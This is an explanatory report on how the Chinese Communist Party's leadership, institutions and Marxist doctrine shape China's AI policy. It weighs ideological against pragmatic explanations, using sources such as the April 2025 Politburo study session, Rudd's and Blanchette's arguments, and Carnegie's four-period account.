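# The Chinese Communist Party leadership and its ideology in decisions about advanced AI

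## Who sets AI policy in China, and under what doctrine

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949, and its top leaders decide how much money and computing power artificial intelligence (AI) receives, what AI systems may tell the public, how the armed forces use them, and which risks officials must guard against. Chinese companies now release some of the strongest AI models that anyone can download, so these decisions matter well beyond China. The few leaders who make these decisions sit on the Politburo and its Standing Committee, and the most powerful by far is Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary since 2012.

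Observers disagree about what motivates the Party's leaders. Some think they follow Marxist doctrine, some that they do whatever brings growth and national strength, and others that Xi Jinping's own wishes explain most of what happens. Judging between these views requires knowing who holds which office, what the official doctrine is, and how the leadership's decisions reach the ministries and provinces.

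### From Party member to general secretary

The Chinese Communist Party's Organization Department, which manages membership and careers, counted nearly 101.29 million Party members at the end of 2025, according to EHangzhou's *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (2026). More than two million people joined that year. Members pay dues and attend study meetings, and membership can help their careers, but it gives them no say over AI policy.

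Officials who hold posts in the Party and the state, known as cadres, rank above ordinary Party members. The Central Organization Department directly manages the careers of roughly 3,000 of them, whom Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) treats as the country's governing elite. They run ministries, provinces, state-owned companies and universities. The people who draft and enforce China's AI rules come from this group.

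Every five years a Party congress chooses the Central Committee. The Standard's *Chinese Communist Party elite body replaces 11 members at key meeting* reports that the 2022 congress chose 205 full members and 171 alternates, who fill seats that fall vacant. After many expulsions, 162 full members and 117 alternates attended the committee's fifth plenum (a full meeting, held about once a year) in October 2026. On paper the Central Committee elects the Politburo and oversees its work. But at this plenum, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the Politburo presided, Xi presented the report on its work and explained the draft resolution, and the committee "fully affirmed" what the Politburo had done.

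The Politburo has 22 members as of late 2026, down from 24 in 2022. Three members have fallen from power (the generals He Weidong and Zhang Youxia, and the former Xinjiang Party chief Ma Xingrui), and General Zhang Shengmin joined in October 2026. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* also gives 22, but it relays a report by The Epoch Times, an outlet fiercely opposed to the Party. Seven men from the Politburo form its Standing Committee, which Outlook India's *China's Politburo Explained* describes as the country's highest decision-making body. Xi Jinping heads both and is also state president and chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces.

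The leadership consists of these 22 people. It does not include officials such as provincial governors, ministers outside the Politburo or the head of the internet regulator, however powerful they may seem.

### The bodies that handle AI

Under Xi, the Party has moved much policy-making into its own commissions, small committees of senior leaders with a permanent office. The commissions set the direction and priorities, and government ministries turn these into plans, budgets and rules.

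The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023, is the senior body for research and technology. It decides national science strategy, large state research projects and the division of work between civilian and military research. Outside analysts generally name Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Standing Committee, as its director. Official reports do not always give him that title. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), which covered his October 2026 meeting with foreign executives, listed only his government post and his seat on the Standing Committee. His prominence at such meetings at least fits the view that he oversees AI for the leadership.

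The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs, has most of the authority over what content AI systems may produce for the public. Its office and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, are one organisation with separate names for its Party and government roles. The regulator writes and enforces the rules for public-facing AI services, including the requirement that generative AI uphold the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of twelve values. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, so he answers to the officials who oversee the media, publishing and ideological education. Li Shulei, a Politburo member, took over that department in 2022.

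Economic and industrial policy runs through the State Council, China's cabinet, under Premier Li Qiang. Three of its ministries matter most for AI. The National Development and Reform Commission drafts the five-year plans and steers large investments such as data centres. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles chips, software and the use of AI in factories. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research programmes and also serves as the office of the new science commission. Zheng Shanjie took over the planning commission in 2023, Yin Hejun the science ministry later that year, and Li Lecheng the industry ministry in 2025. Li Lecheng's predecessor, Jin Zhuanglong, was among the officials whose punishment the October 2026 plenum confirmed. Posts at this level change hands with little notice, so the officeholders may change within months.

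The military answers to the Central Military Commission, not the State Council. The commission, chaired by Xi, decides how the People's Liberation Army buys and uses AI. It had seven members in 2022, but Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that purges have since left only two: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who became known for investigating other officers for corruption.

These bodies can have conflicting priorities, as when a ministry wants AI in every factory and office but a regulator worries about what AI systems will say about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. None of them can overrule the others, so serious disputes have to go to the Standing Committee, which Xi chairs.

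### The layers of official doctrine

All of these people work under an official doctrine. The Party's constitution lists guiding theories, and each generation of leaders has added to them without removing any.

Marxism-Leninism is the oldest part of the Party's doctrine. From Marx the Party takes the idea that the way a society produces things shapes its politics and culture, and that capitalism will eventually give way to communism. From Lenin it takes the idea that a disciplined party must lead that transition and not share power with rivals. Mao Zedong Thought adapted this to a poor country of peasants and added the rule that the Party commands the army. Deng Xiaoping Theory grew out of the economic reforms that began in 1978. Its main claims are that China is still at an early stage of socialism, so raising production is the central task, and that a socialist country may use markets.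 Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led the Party between Deng and Xi, made shorter additions. Jiang's opened the Party to private entrepreneurs, and Hu's called for more balanced growth. The newest part is Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era, which the Party wrote into its constitution in 2017. Its central principle is the Party's leadership over everything. The Party is still adding to it, and at the October 2026 plenum the Central Committee announced a "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building" as one of its components.

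The layers of the doctrine are not fully consistent. Mao collectivised farms and Deng let farmers sell their crops, yet both men are on the list, so a leader who wants to change course can usually find a passage to support him. The doctrine also includes an instruction to learn from results. Deng revived Mao's slogan "Seek truth from facts" to do away with much of Mao's economic policy. The communique of October 2026 credits the Party with the courage to "uphold truth and correct errors", though the leadership decides what counts as an error.

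Officials must study the doctrine, repeat it and show how their own work follows from it. After the October 2026 plenum, for example, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, called its staff and the cyberspace offices of every province to a video meeting on 5 November. According to the regulator's *中央网信办召开全国网信系统学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神宣讲活动视频动员会* (2026), the meeting was meant to bring the "thoughts and actions" of officials into line with the plenum. Senior staff would lecture to officials and online platform companies, and there would be recorded lessons and an online study column.

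Five days later Zhuang gave the first lecture himself, to about 300 people in Shijiazhuang. He told them to grasp the "Two Establishes" and carry out the "Two Upholds", according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *全国网信系统学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神首场宣讲报告会在河北石家庄举行* (2026). In these loyalty formulas, the "Two Establishes" refer to the Party having established Xi as its core and his Thought as its guide, and the "Two Upholds" are the duty to uphold Xi's position as core and the authority of the Central Committee.

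Able officials don't just repeat the Party's formulas but also use them to claim authority for their agencies. Zhuang (2026), *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, begins with what Xi told the Politburo about the internet in November 2025, including his warning that a Party that fails the test of the internet will also fail the test of staying in power. It then describes the reach of Zhuang's own field of work, which he says now extends from online information to data, algorithms, large AI models and AI agents. Zhuang may believe all of this, but he would have had good reason to write the same article even if he did not, because a quotation from Xi is the best support an agency can have when it claims authority over new areas.

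A dogmatic leader keeps a policy because doctrine requires it, despite evidence that it is failing. A pragmatic leader changes the means when results are bad, though his ends may stay fixed. For the Party's leaders, the first of these ends is the Party's own rule. Neither their talk of Marx nor their determination to stay in power is therefore proof of dogmatism. To call a decision dogmatic, one would have to show that the policy was failing, that the leaders knew it, and that they kept it for the sake of doctrine rather than for another reason, such as fear of looking weak.

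Only the Party leadership can change AI policy and rewrite the doctrine to agree with it, so its dogmatism matters more than that of ordinary members or officials. Ordinary members do not make AI policy, so how devout they are has no effect on it. Officials have to sound devout whatever they think, and their superiors judge them by how well they carry out instructions. Surveys of Party members and speeches by provincial officials therefore cannot replace evidence about the 22 people at the top.

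### The study session of 25 April 2025

The Politburo held a "collective study session" on AI in April 2025. Under Xi, it has held these sessions roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a regular meeting. Each session has a single topic. One or more experts from a university or think tank lecture on it, the members discuss it, and Xi makes a speech. State media then publish a summary. AI had been the topic once before, in October 2018. According to UDN's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026), no other frontier technology has come up twice.

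The lecturer at the Politburo's 20th collective study session, in 2025, was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. He works on computer vision and pattern recognition, an older branch of AI than the language models behind chatbots. Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), has one sentence on his lecture and one on the discussion that followed, and otherwise reports only Xi's remarks.

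Xi's speech, as summarised, was mostly a list of tasks. China should use its "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", in which the state directs money and talent to chosen technologies and companies do much of the work. It should rely on itself, master advanced chips and basic software, and apply AI across industry. Officials should support AI through procurement, taxes, intellectual property rules and education. Xi also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for faster work on laws and regulations, and systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. He ended with international cooperation and help for poorer countries.

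Officials will go by the wording of the summary, which uses the Chinese term for "controllable" (可控) twice, with different meanings. In Xi's call for an "autonomously controllable" system of chips and software, it means that foreign suppliers cannot cut the system off. In his call for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, it can mean human control over machines, political control over what they produce, or both. The word translated as "safe" is also ambiguous, because it can mean "secure". A ministry that favours chip factories and a laboratory that worries about AI escaping human control can therefore both cite the speech to justify their budgets.

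In Webster and Loke's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, the China analyst Paul Triolo describes study sessions as a way for experts to brief the leaders and for Xi to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. The signaling may be the more important function, since the Politburo could learn about AI in private. The public learned almost nothing about the lecture itself, but the summary went out the next day to every official in the country.

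After a major speech by Xi, provincial Party committees routinely meet to "convey and study" it, and provincial leaders declare their support, a practice known as *biaotai*, or stating one's position. Local newspapers print the declarations, often with a list of the province's own projects. Since nobody declares opposition, the declarations reveal little about what a provincial leader thinks. The projects are more informative because they cost money. On 29 April, four days after the session, Xi visited an incubator in Shanghai for companies that build large AI models, which made it even clearer to officials and investors where he wanted them to direct their efforts.

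In August 2025 the State Council published its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, a plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a usage rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It matches Xi's call in April to concentrate on applications, but Premier Li Qiang had already announced an "AI Plus" initiative in March 2024, so the April session more likely gave weight and urgency to work that the ministries had begun. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, wrote in Webster and Loke's forum that it was unclear whether Xi's remarks on risk would speed anything up, because China's standard-setting bodies already had detailed work plans.

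The policy then went into the national plan. In October 2025 the Central Committee's fourth plenum recommended fully implementing "AI Plus" from 2026 to 2030. Such recommendations feed into the final draft of the five-year plan, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank, so the legislature has little left to decide when it formally approves the plan.

In August 2026, Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) described the Party's record on AI in almost the same words as the summary of the April 2025 session, including the "systematic leap" in the country's "comprehensive AI strength". An official chronology in Qianlong's *人工智能发展的中国之道* (2026) runs from the first mention of AI in a five-year plan in 2016 to "AI Plus" and credits the whole course to Xi's guidance. It does not show whether he designed the policy, chose among options that ministries put to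 him or simply approved it.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Researchers outside the leadership rely mainly on meeting summaries, published speeches, documents issued by the Party and the State Council, and appointments and dismissals. They cannot read minutes of Politburo debates or voting records, if members vote at all, and they cannot directly observe what any leader privately believes.

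Xinhua's summary was the fullest public account of the April 2025 Politburo session, but outsiders still don't know what Zheng told members about language models, whether anyone asked about the danger of losing control of AI, or whether anyone disagreed with Xi. Plenum communiques don't reveal disagreement either. The October 2026 communique says participants agreed "unanimously", as these communiques always do. Even dismissals can take a long time to become public. Liu Jianchao, who ran the Party's relations with foreign parties, disappeared from public view in August 2025, and according to Mint, officials confirmed that he was under investigation only with the plenum in October 2026.

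Analysts have drawn different conclusions from the summary, which gives too little detail to rule any of them out. In the DigiChina forum, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted that it does not mention language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most intellectual work as well as people. She took this, together with the choice of an old-school lecturer, as a sign that these developments were of no special interest to the Politburo, but added that the leaders might simply prefer not to emphasise them in public. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought that policymakers tacitly supported AGI as long as it was useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Wagner and Zhou considered it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the most extreme risks were on the agenda that afternoon.

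One of the better methods is to compare each new text with earlier ones. The phrase about safe, reliable and controllable AI dates back to the 2018 session, so its return in 2025 is not very informative, but Wagner and Zhou could find no earlier case of the leadership calling AI risks "unprecedented". The Party edits these summaries carefully, so a change like that is probably deliberate. It is good evidence of what the leadership wants officials to take seriously, but weaker evidence of what its members themselves fear.

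Every official must praise the doctrine, so praise doesn't distinguish those who believe it from those protecting their careers. Spending, targets and appointments are harder to fake than praise. They are most informative when following the doctrine would produce worse results, because the leadership must then give up one for the other.

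## The view that doctrine guides the leadership

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who speaks Chinese, has made the most detailed case that Xi Jinping believes the Party's doctrine and governs by it. His book *On Xi Jinping*, which grew out of his doctoral thesis at Oxford, was published in October 2024, while he was Australia's ambassador in Washington. In *Is Xi Jinping a Marxist?*, Blanchette (2024) rejected much of what Rudd says about Marx but called the book the most comprehensive analysis of Xi so far. He added that Rudd is probably the only author of such a study who has spent time alone with Xi, during a visit to Canberra in 2010.

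### The case for "Marxist nationalism"

Rudd calls Xi's outlook "Marxist nationalism". In the abstract of his thesis, *China's new Marxist nationalism* (2022), he describes three shifts. Politics moved left, by which he means that the Party took back power over all public policy and Xi rose above his colleagues. Economic thinking also moved left, towards state intervention, a preference for state-owned companies over private ones, and more equal incomes. Nationalism moved right, towards open assertion of Chinese power.

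This account relies on two ideas from Marxist philosophy. Historical materialism is the theory that economic production, and the class struggles around it, carry history through stages in a known direction, so a leader who accepts it can expect capitalist America to decline as socialist China advances, whatever happens in a given year. Dialectical materialism is the theory that change comes from the clash of opposed forces. A leader who accepts it will see private tycoons, religious movements, Western-influenced organisations and the United States as opponents in one long struggle. Rudd (2022) wrote in *The World According to Xi Jinping*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that under Xi "ideology drives policy more often than the other way around".

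Rudd's evidence comes mainly from Xi's own texts and what followed them. In 2013 Xi told a closed conference on propaganda that "the disintegration of a regime often starts from the ideological area". He then purged opponents, largely through an anti-corruption campaign that had begun before the speech, and later introduced a Party-wide programme of political education. In 2017 he told the Party congress that China's main problem was now "unbalanced and inadequate development". This had practical force because Party theory holds that each period has one main problem, called the principal contradiction, and officials must organise their work around it. In a speech printed in the Party's theory journal in 2021, Xi described China as standing at a new starting point. Rudd reads this as a break with Deng Xiaoping, who expected the early stage of socialism, with its inequality, to last for a very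 long time. By then Xi had also announced "common prosperity", a programme to narrow income gaps partly through donations that the rich were to make "voluntarily".

Rudd also argues that Xi changed the Party's language about China's strength before China built artificial islands in the South China Sea, held missile exercises around Taiwan and put trade pressure on other countries. If he is right about the order, someone who had read the speeches closely could have predicted the policies. Rudd adds that Xi has published far more on theory than any Chinese leader since Mao, and that senior officials and many of the scholars who advise the government take the concepts seriously. Blanchette cites a related argument by the American diplomat George Kennan, who wrote in 1947 that Soviet leaders could think about the world only in Marxist terms because their education had given them no others.

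Parts of the case fit other explanations just as well. The leftward turn in politics, as Rudd defines it, involves strengthening the Party and raising the leader above his colleagues, which a leader who cared only about his own position would also do. Nationalism isn't evidence of Marxist belief either, since Marx expected workers to unite across borders. The remaining evidence is economic policy, whose course Rudd calls "uneven, contested, and at times contradictory". In late 2013 the Central Committee promised markets "the decisive role" in allocating resources, and the reforms stalled only in 2015. Rudd attributes the change to Xi's loss of confidence in markets after the global financial crisis of 2008 and the Chinese stock-market crash of 2015. But a leader could lose confidence in markets because of those events without being guided by Marxism.

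### What Xi and the Party wrote

The most important text for this view is a speech Xi gave to the newly elected Central Committee on 5 January 2013, seven weeks after he became general secretary. The Party kept most of it from the public for six years, until *Qiushi* printed a version. Tanner Greer, who translated that version, cautions in Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019) that outsiders can't know how it differs from the speech. The official English version is Xi's *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2024).

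Xi told the committee that China's system is socialism "and nothing else", and he rejected the label "state capitalism". He said that capitalism is bound to fail and socialism to prevail, and that Marx and Engels's analysis of capitalism is not obsolete. He complained that some comrades thought communism was out of reach because they lacked faith in historical materialism. The complaint is evidence that some of the Party's most senior officials were not believers, since he would hardly have raised it with them otherwise.

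He was in no hurry, though. He quoted Deng's remark that building socialism would take "several dozens" of generations, and pointed out that only some seventy have passed since Confucius. He expected Western countries to lead in economics, science, technology and military power for a long time, and told the committee to respect capitalism's ability to correct itself. The Politburo can't work out next year's spending on chips from a belief about the next thousand years. But a believer could take from it a general attitude that the rivalry with the West will be long, that socialism must in the end become the more productive system, and that China must not abandon its own system while it is behind. Translations differ in how ambitious they make the passage sound. In the official English the goal is to "win the competitive edge", while in Greer's translation it is to have "the dominant position".

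In the speech, Xi also explained the Soviet collapse. He said that Soviet leaders repudiated Lenin and Stalin, and that in the confusion Party organisations stopped working and the army stopped obeying. He concluded that the Chinese Party must never fully repudiate Mao. This explanation gives ideas a power that Marx mostly gave to economics, and its lesson about how a party keeps control owes more to Lenin than to Marx.

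The same fear runs through Document No. 9, a secret notice that the Central Committee's General Office sent to provinces, ministries and the army on 22 April 2013. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained the text, and ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) is a full translation. The General Office listed seven "false ideological trends" that officials had to combat:

- Western constitutional democracy, including the separation of powers and independent courts
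- "universal values", meaning the claim that Western freedom, democracy and human rights apply to everyone
- civil society, meaning the idea that individual rights in social life should be free from state obstruction
- neoliberalism, including complete privatisation
- the Western idea of journalism, with the press as a "Fourth Estate"
- "historical nihilism", meaning accounts of the past that discredit the Party
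- doubts about reform and opening, or about whether China's system is really socialist

Under the last heading, the General Office condemned both people who say market reform has gone too far and those who say real reform has yet to happen. A Marxist who complains that China has become capitalist is therefore as much in the wrong as a liberal. The notice protects the Party's current line, whatever that is, and its orders are about control: officials must give incorrect views no outlet, and media chiefs must share the Central Committee's ideology. In 2013, ChinaFile's editors were unsure whether the notice expressed the view of one faction or of the central leadership. According to its text, the central leadership approved it, and the subsequent arrests and pressure against rights lawyers, academics and journalists make it unlikely that a faction was acting alone.

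### From productive forces to AI

Marx's theory of history has more direct consequences for technology. The productive forces are workers, their skills and their tools. The relations of production are the arrangements that determine who owns the tools, who works for whom and how they divide the product. These relations form the economic base of a society, which supports a superstructure of law, government and ideas. As the productive forces grow, the old relations begin to hold production back until people change them, and the superstructure changes in turn. In his best-known example, Marx linked the hand mill to a society of feudal lords and the steam mill to a society of industrial capitalists.

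Xi set out this theory in a speech for Marx's 200th birthday on 4 May 2018. The official extract, *Study and Practice Marxism* (2025), calls the productive forces the most dynamic and revolutionary factor in social progress, and says that the Party must keep adjusting the relations of production and the superstructure to fit them. If Xi means it, AI is much more than another industry, because a technology that can do many kinds of work could change who owns what, and eventually how the country is governed. But the Party's rule, which is also part of the superstructure, is meant to stay whatever AI does to the economy. The extract ends with the demand that members uphold the Party's overall leadership and the authority of the Central Committee.

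In September 2023, on a tour of Heilongjiang province, Xi introduced a new term, "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力). The Party's main economic conference took it up that December. On 31 January 2024 he explained it in full to the Politburo at a study session, and *Qiushi* later published the speech, titled in English *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority* (2024). According to Xinhua's summary of the Chinese article, he defines these forces as advanced productive forces led by innovation. They arise from breakthroughs in technology, new ways of combining labour, capital and other inputs, and the upgrading of industry. He says he introduced the idea because productive forces are the root driver of human society and the "ultimate cause" of all social change and political transformation.

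Trivium China's *Xi's big idea* (2024) pointed out that Xi named a large rise in total factor productivity as the core sign of success for "new quality productive forces", a doctrinal concept. Total factor productivity is A in the usual textbook formula for output, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. It rises when output grows faster than additional machines and workers can explain. Economists outside the Marxist tradition developed this measure, and the leadership can use it to find out that a policy is failing.

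State media nevertheless presented the term as theory. A Xinhua commentary, translated in part by Sinocism (2024), a newsletter on Chinese politics, called it an "innovation and development" of Marx's theory of productive forces. The State Council used the same vocabulary in August 2025, when its "AI Plus" opinions called for AI to bring about a revolutionary leap in the productive forces and deep changes in the relations of production. University theorists are working out what those changes might be. Wu Yiyang and colleagues (2024), in *形成同数字新质生产力相适应的生产关系*, an article from Fudan University's School of Marxism, argue that digital and intelligent technology must lose its character as capital and serve society. They recommend property rules for data, a better distribution of income and a stronger "socialist market economy", all of which were already Party policy.

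If doctrine guides the leadership, it should lead to several choices about AI. The leaders would push AI into factories, farms and laboratories, because Marxism holds that production drives history. They would pay heavily for domestic chips and software, because they expect a long rivalry between socialism and capitalism. They would control what AI systems tell the public, even when this makes the products worse, because they think the Soviet Union fell through ideological confusion. And they would change who owns AI and who profits from it, because in Marxist theory new productive forces require new relations of production.

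The leadership has done the first two of these, but a leader with no interest in Marx who wanted growth and safety from American export controls would do the same. Any one-party government that fears criticism would also have reason to do the third. Only the fourth would distinguish a Marxist leader, and the evidence for it is weak. Private companies still build most of China's leading AI models. The campaign against technology firms that began in 2020 did bring them under closer control, but how much Marxism motivated it is disputed.

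*Geopolitics* (2025), an article in a political science journal, goes further and treats China's AI plans as instruments of ideology. It rests on a close reading of the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan and the national AI plan of 2017, and finds centralised control and social stability built into both. That description is fair, but Chinese ministries write every plan in the Party's language, so the wording can't show whether the same investments would have gone ahead without the ideology.

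### Which comes first, the doctrine or the decision?

Many observers think that the leaders decide first and find a doctrine to justify the decision afterwards. Their usual example is Deng. In the late 1970s farmers in some poor areas began to divide collective land among households, harvests improved, and the leadership allowed the practice to spread. The Party congress of 1987 then made the "primary stage of socialism" the official basis of reform, years after the policies it justified. Deng had little patience for doctrinal dispute, and Rudd quotes him telling a Party conference in 1981 to dispense with theory. Rudd accepts that the Deng era was pragmatic but argues that Xi ended that pragmatism.

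Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung of SOAS in London doubt that claim. In *The Political Thought of Xi Jinping* (2024), as Blanchette reports, they conclude that Xi's Thought is "mostly, if not exclusively" about the security of the regime and its leader, and that what he takes from Marxism-Leninism is Lenin's organisation and discipline. Blanchette accepts that Xi believes history is moving towards China's rise, but finds little Marxism in what Xi has done. The government jails labour activists and student Marxists. In October 2021 Xi warned in *Qiushi* against "welfareism" that supports lazy people. By late 2024 "common prosperity" had faded from policy discussion, and the government had not reformed taxes on the scale that redistribution would need. On matters Xi does care about, such as national security, he has forced through sweeping changes against stiff opposition.

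This last comparison is the strongest part of Blanchette's argument, because it measures effort rather than words. The rest is weaker because it compares Xi with Marx, when the test should be the doctrine the Party teaches now. Marx thought that under the first stage of communism people would receive goods according to the work they did, and the Party holds that China has not even completed the early stage of socialism. A sincere believer in that doctrine could refuse a welfare state. He could also jail student Marxists, because Lenin allowed no rival organisations.

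In *Does Xi's ideology matter?* (2024), a review of Rudd's book, the historian John Fitzgerald doubts that ideology causes policy at all. He argues that Xi uses his speeches to announce where he is taking the country, so they predict policy without causing it. In his view, officials understand from the Marxist wording that the order is beyond question, "however unreasonable or unrealistic" it may be. If so, the correlation Rudd finds between speeches and policies is real but does little to show that ideology drives policy, because both come from decisions Xi had already made. Fitzgerald also quotes a 2009 American diplomatic record in which a former roommate of Xi's describes him as "supremely pragmatic" and driven by ambition and self-protection. This is one man's judgement, based on knowing Xi in his youth, and it dates from before Xi took power.

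A good reply to Fitzgerald is that doctrine can shape policy even if it justifies decisions after the fact, because it limits what officials may propose. Timothy Heath, an American analyst whom Greer quotes, explains that the Party writes its theoretical terms for officials and doesn't much care that ordinary people mock the terms. Once a term such as "socialist harmonious society" passes a check against Marxist theory, officials develop it into policies on health care, pensions and schools. A proposal that fits no approved term can't get started, and officials put themselves in danger if they propose something that fits a forbidden one.

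Doctrine limits which AI policies officials can safely propose, even if no one in the leadership believes in Marxism. An official who wants to support AI can cite new quality productive forces when proposing state funds, procurement or a market for data. But an official worried about police use of AI can't safely propose oversight by independent courts, investigation by a free press or audits by citizens' groups, because Document No. 9 condemns the ideas behind all three. In many other countries, these institutions discover when an AI system has harmed people.

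Doctrine binds officials much more tightly than it binds the leadership. In April 2013 the General Office condemned faith in the "omnipotence" of markets, and seven months later the Central Committee gave markets the decisive role. Only the top leaders had the authority to reconcile the two positions. But they choose mostly among options that officials bring to them, and may never consider those that officials are afraid to propose. So doctrine may still narrow the leadership's decisions, even though the leadership can rewrite it at any time.

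### Belief, loyalty and control

People who recite a doctrine may believe it, want to show loyalty to a superior, or use it to make others conform. The same speech can reflect all three.

Loyalty explains officials' use of ideological language better than it explains Xi's. An official who repeats a phrase to please a superior adopts it as soon as the superior does, whether or not he understands it, and drops it just as quickly. The phrase "new quality productive forces" spread this way. Trivium China observed that it had become a buzzword by early 2024, although there had been little explanation of what it meant. Xi has no superior to please. In January 2013 he may have had some reason to reassure retired leaders that he would not become a Chinese Gorbachev, but he still talks about Marx long after he stopped needing their approval.

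The Party punishes unauthorised Marxism as readily as liberalism, as we would expect if doctrine is a tool of control. Blanchette argues that criticism from the left is especially dangerous to the Party, because only the left can challenge its claim to be socialist on the Party's own terms. Xi therefore keeps Marxist discussion under strict supervision. This is strong evidence that the Party uses doctrine for control, but it is not evidence against belief, since churches that persecuted heretics were often full of believers.

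It is hardest to establish whether the leaders believe the doctrine. One sign would be that they say the same things in private as in public. Xi's speech of January 2013 is limited evidence of this. He gave it behind closed doors and said much the same as he later said in public, but he was addressing several hundred people whom he wanted to discipline. Minutes of small meetings would be far better evidence. Blanchette notes that Russian and Chinese archives, when they opened for a time, showed Cold War leaders had made key decisions partly on ideological grounds, and he expects historians to find the same of Xi. That record is a reason not to assume that the leaders must be cynics.

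Until such minutes appear, outsiders have to judge by the leadership's choices. One possible test uses total factor productivity, Xi's own measure. If it fell in the sectors that the state favours and the leaders kept the policy anyway because public ownership must dominate, that would support the view that doctrine guides them. In the cases so far, the leadership has kept the Leninist parts of the doctrine, such as Party control of the army, the media and companies, whatever the consequences. It has been much more flexible about equality.

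AI may be a sharper test than any of these. If a few private companies can replace large numbers of workers, a leadership that believed its own theory would change who owns the systems and who receives the income, without waiting for protests and even if growth slowed somewhat. One that cared mainly about staying in power would pay the unemployed just enough to keep them quiet. The fading of "common prosperity" suggests that China has the second kind of leadership.

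## The view that results guide the leadership

Many analysts explain China's AI policy without reference to Marx. They think the leaders want economic growth, jobs and technology that foreigners can't cut off, and change a policy when it fails to deliver these. As evidence, they point out that since 2017 the same leader, working under the same doctrine, first left AI companies largely alone, then regulated them hard, and then eased off.

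### Four periods of AI policy

The most systematic version of this account is *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Singer and Sheehan explain the turns in policy by the state of the economy and the leaders' confidence in Chinese technology. They argue that the leaders use technology to raise growth and go easy on companies when they think China is behind, and tighten control when they think it is strong.

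The first period began in July 2017, when the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. The science ministry took charge, there were few rules, and provinces competed for companies with subsidies and research parks. China's share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, when the American share was 38 percent. Since the plan came out midway through 2017, it probably caused little of that rise, but it did steer existing state investment funds towards AI.

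In the second period, from 2020 to late 2022, the internet regulator became the main authority. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition by then, and many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, so it seemed able to withstand strict rules. The regulator made companies register their recommendation algorithms and told them to spread "positive energy", a demand too vague to enforce.

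The release of ChatGPT ended this confidence in November 2022, a month after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Economic growth fell to 3.1 percent that year, according to Singer and Sheehan, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The regulator softened its draft rules for generative AI within three months, and the government put off a general AI law. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, gained influence over AI policy as the regulator lost it.

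The fourth period started with the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. The leaders' confidence returned, but the economy stayed weak, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter. Singer and Sheehan note that their two causes now pushed policy in opposite directions for the first time. They saw early signs of tighter control, such as provincial officials screening DeepSeek's investors, but did not predict which cause would have more influence.

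Singer and Sheehan's account gets the general direction right, but growth and confidence rose and fell together in the first three periods, so those periods can't show which matters more. Its dates are also imprecise. It starts the strict period in early 2020, when the first pandemic lockdown was shrinking the economy, but the actions against companies that it cites began that November, during the recovery. New rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023, after the easing had supposedly begun. Ministries tend to finish what they have started, so a change of mind among the leaders can take months to affect policy.

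### "AI Plus" and the warnings about waste

The "AI Plus" initiative fits well with the view that results guide the leadership, because it rewards use rather than prestige. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a slogan that helped officials raise money but gave no ministry a task. The next month, the State Council (2025) issued formal opinions on the initiative that set usage targets for 2027 and 2030.

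China is to enter "a new stage of intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). In manufacturing, the government also plans to pick 1,000 companies as examples for others to copy, according to CSET's translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. Neither target requires China to have the world's best AI model.

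Progress so far is hard to compare with the 70 percent target for 2027, which applies to new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). In December 2026 an industry ministry official said that more than 30 percent of large manufacturers were using AI, as VietnamPlus' *Ngành AI Trung Quốc vượt 180 tỷ USD* (2026) reports. At the screen maker BOE, for example, an AI system finds tiny defects in display panels and plans the repair. But a usage rate doesn't measure whether firms benefit from the technology, and an official can raise it by buying software that nobody needs. Total factor productivity, Xi's own measure, would be a better test.

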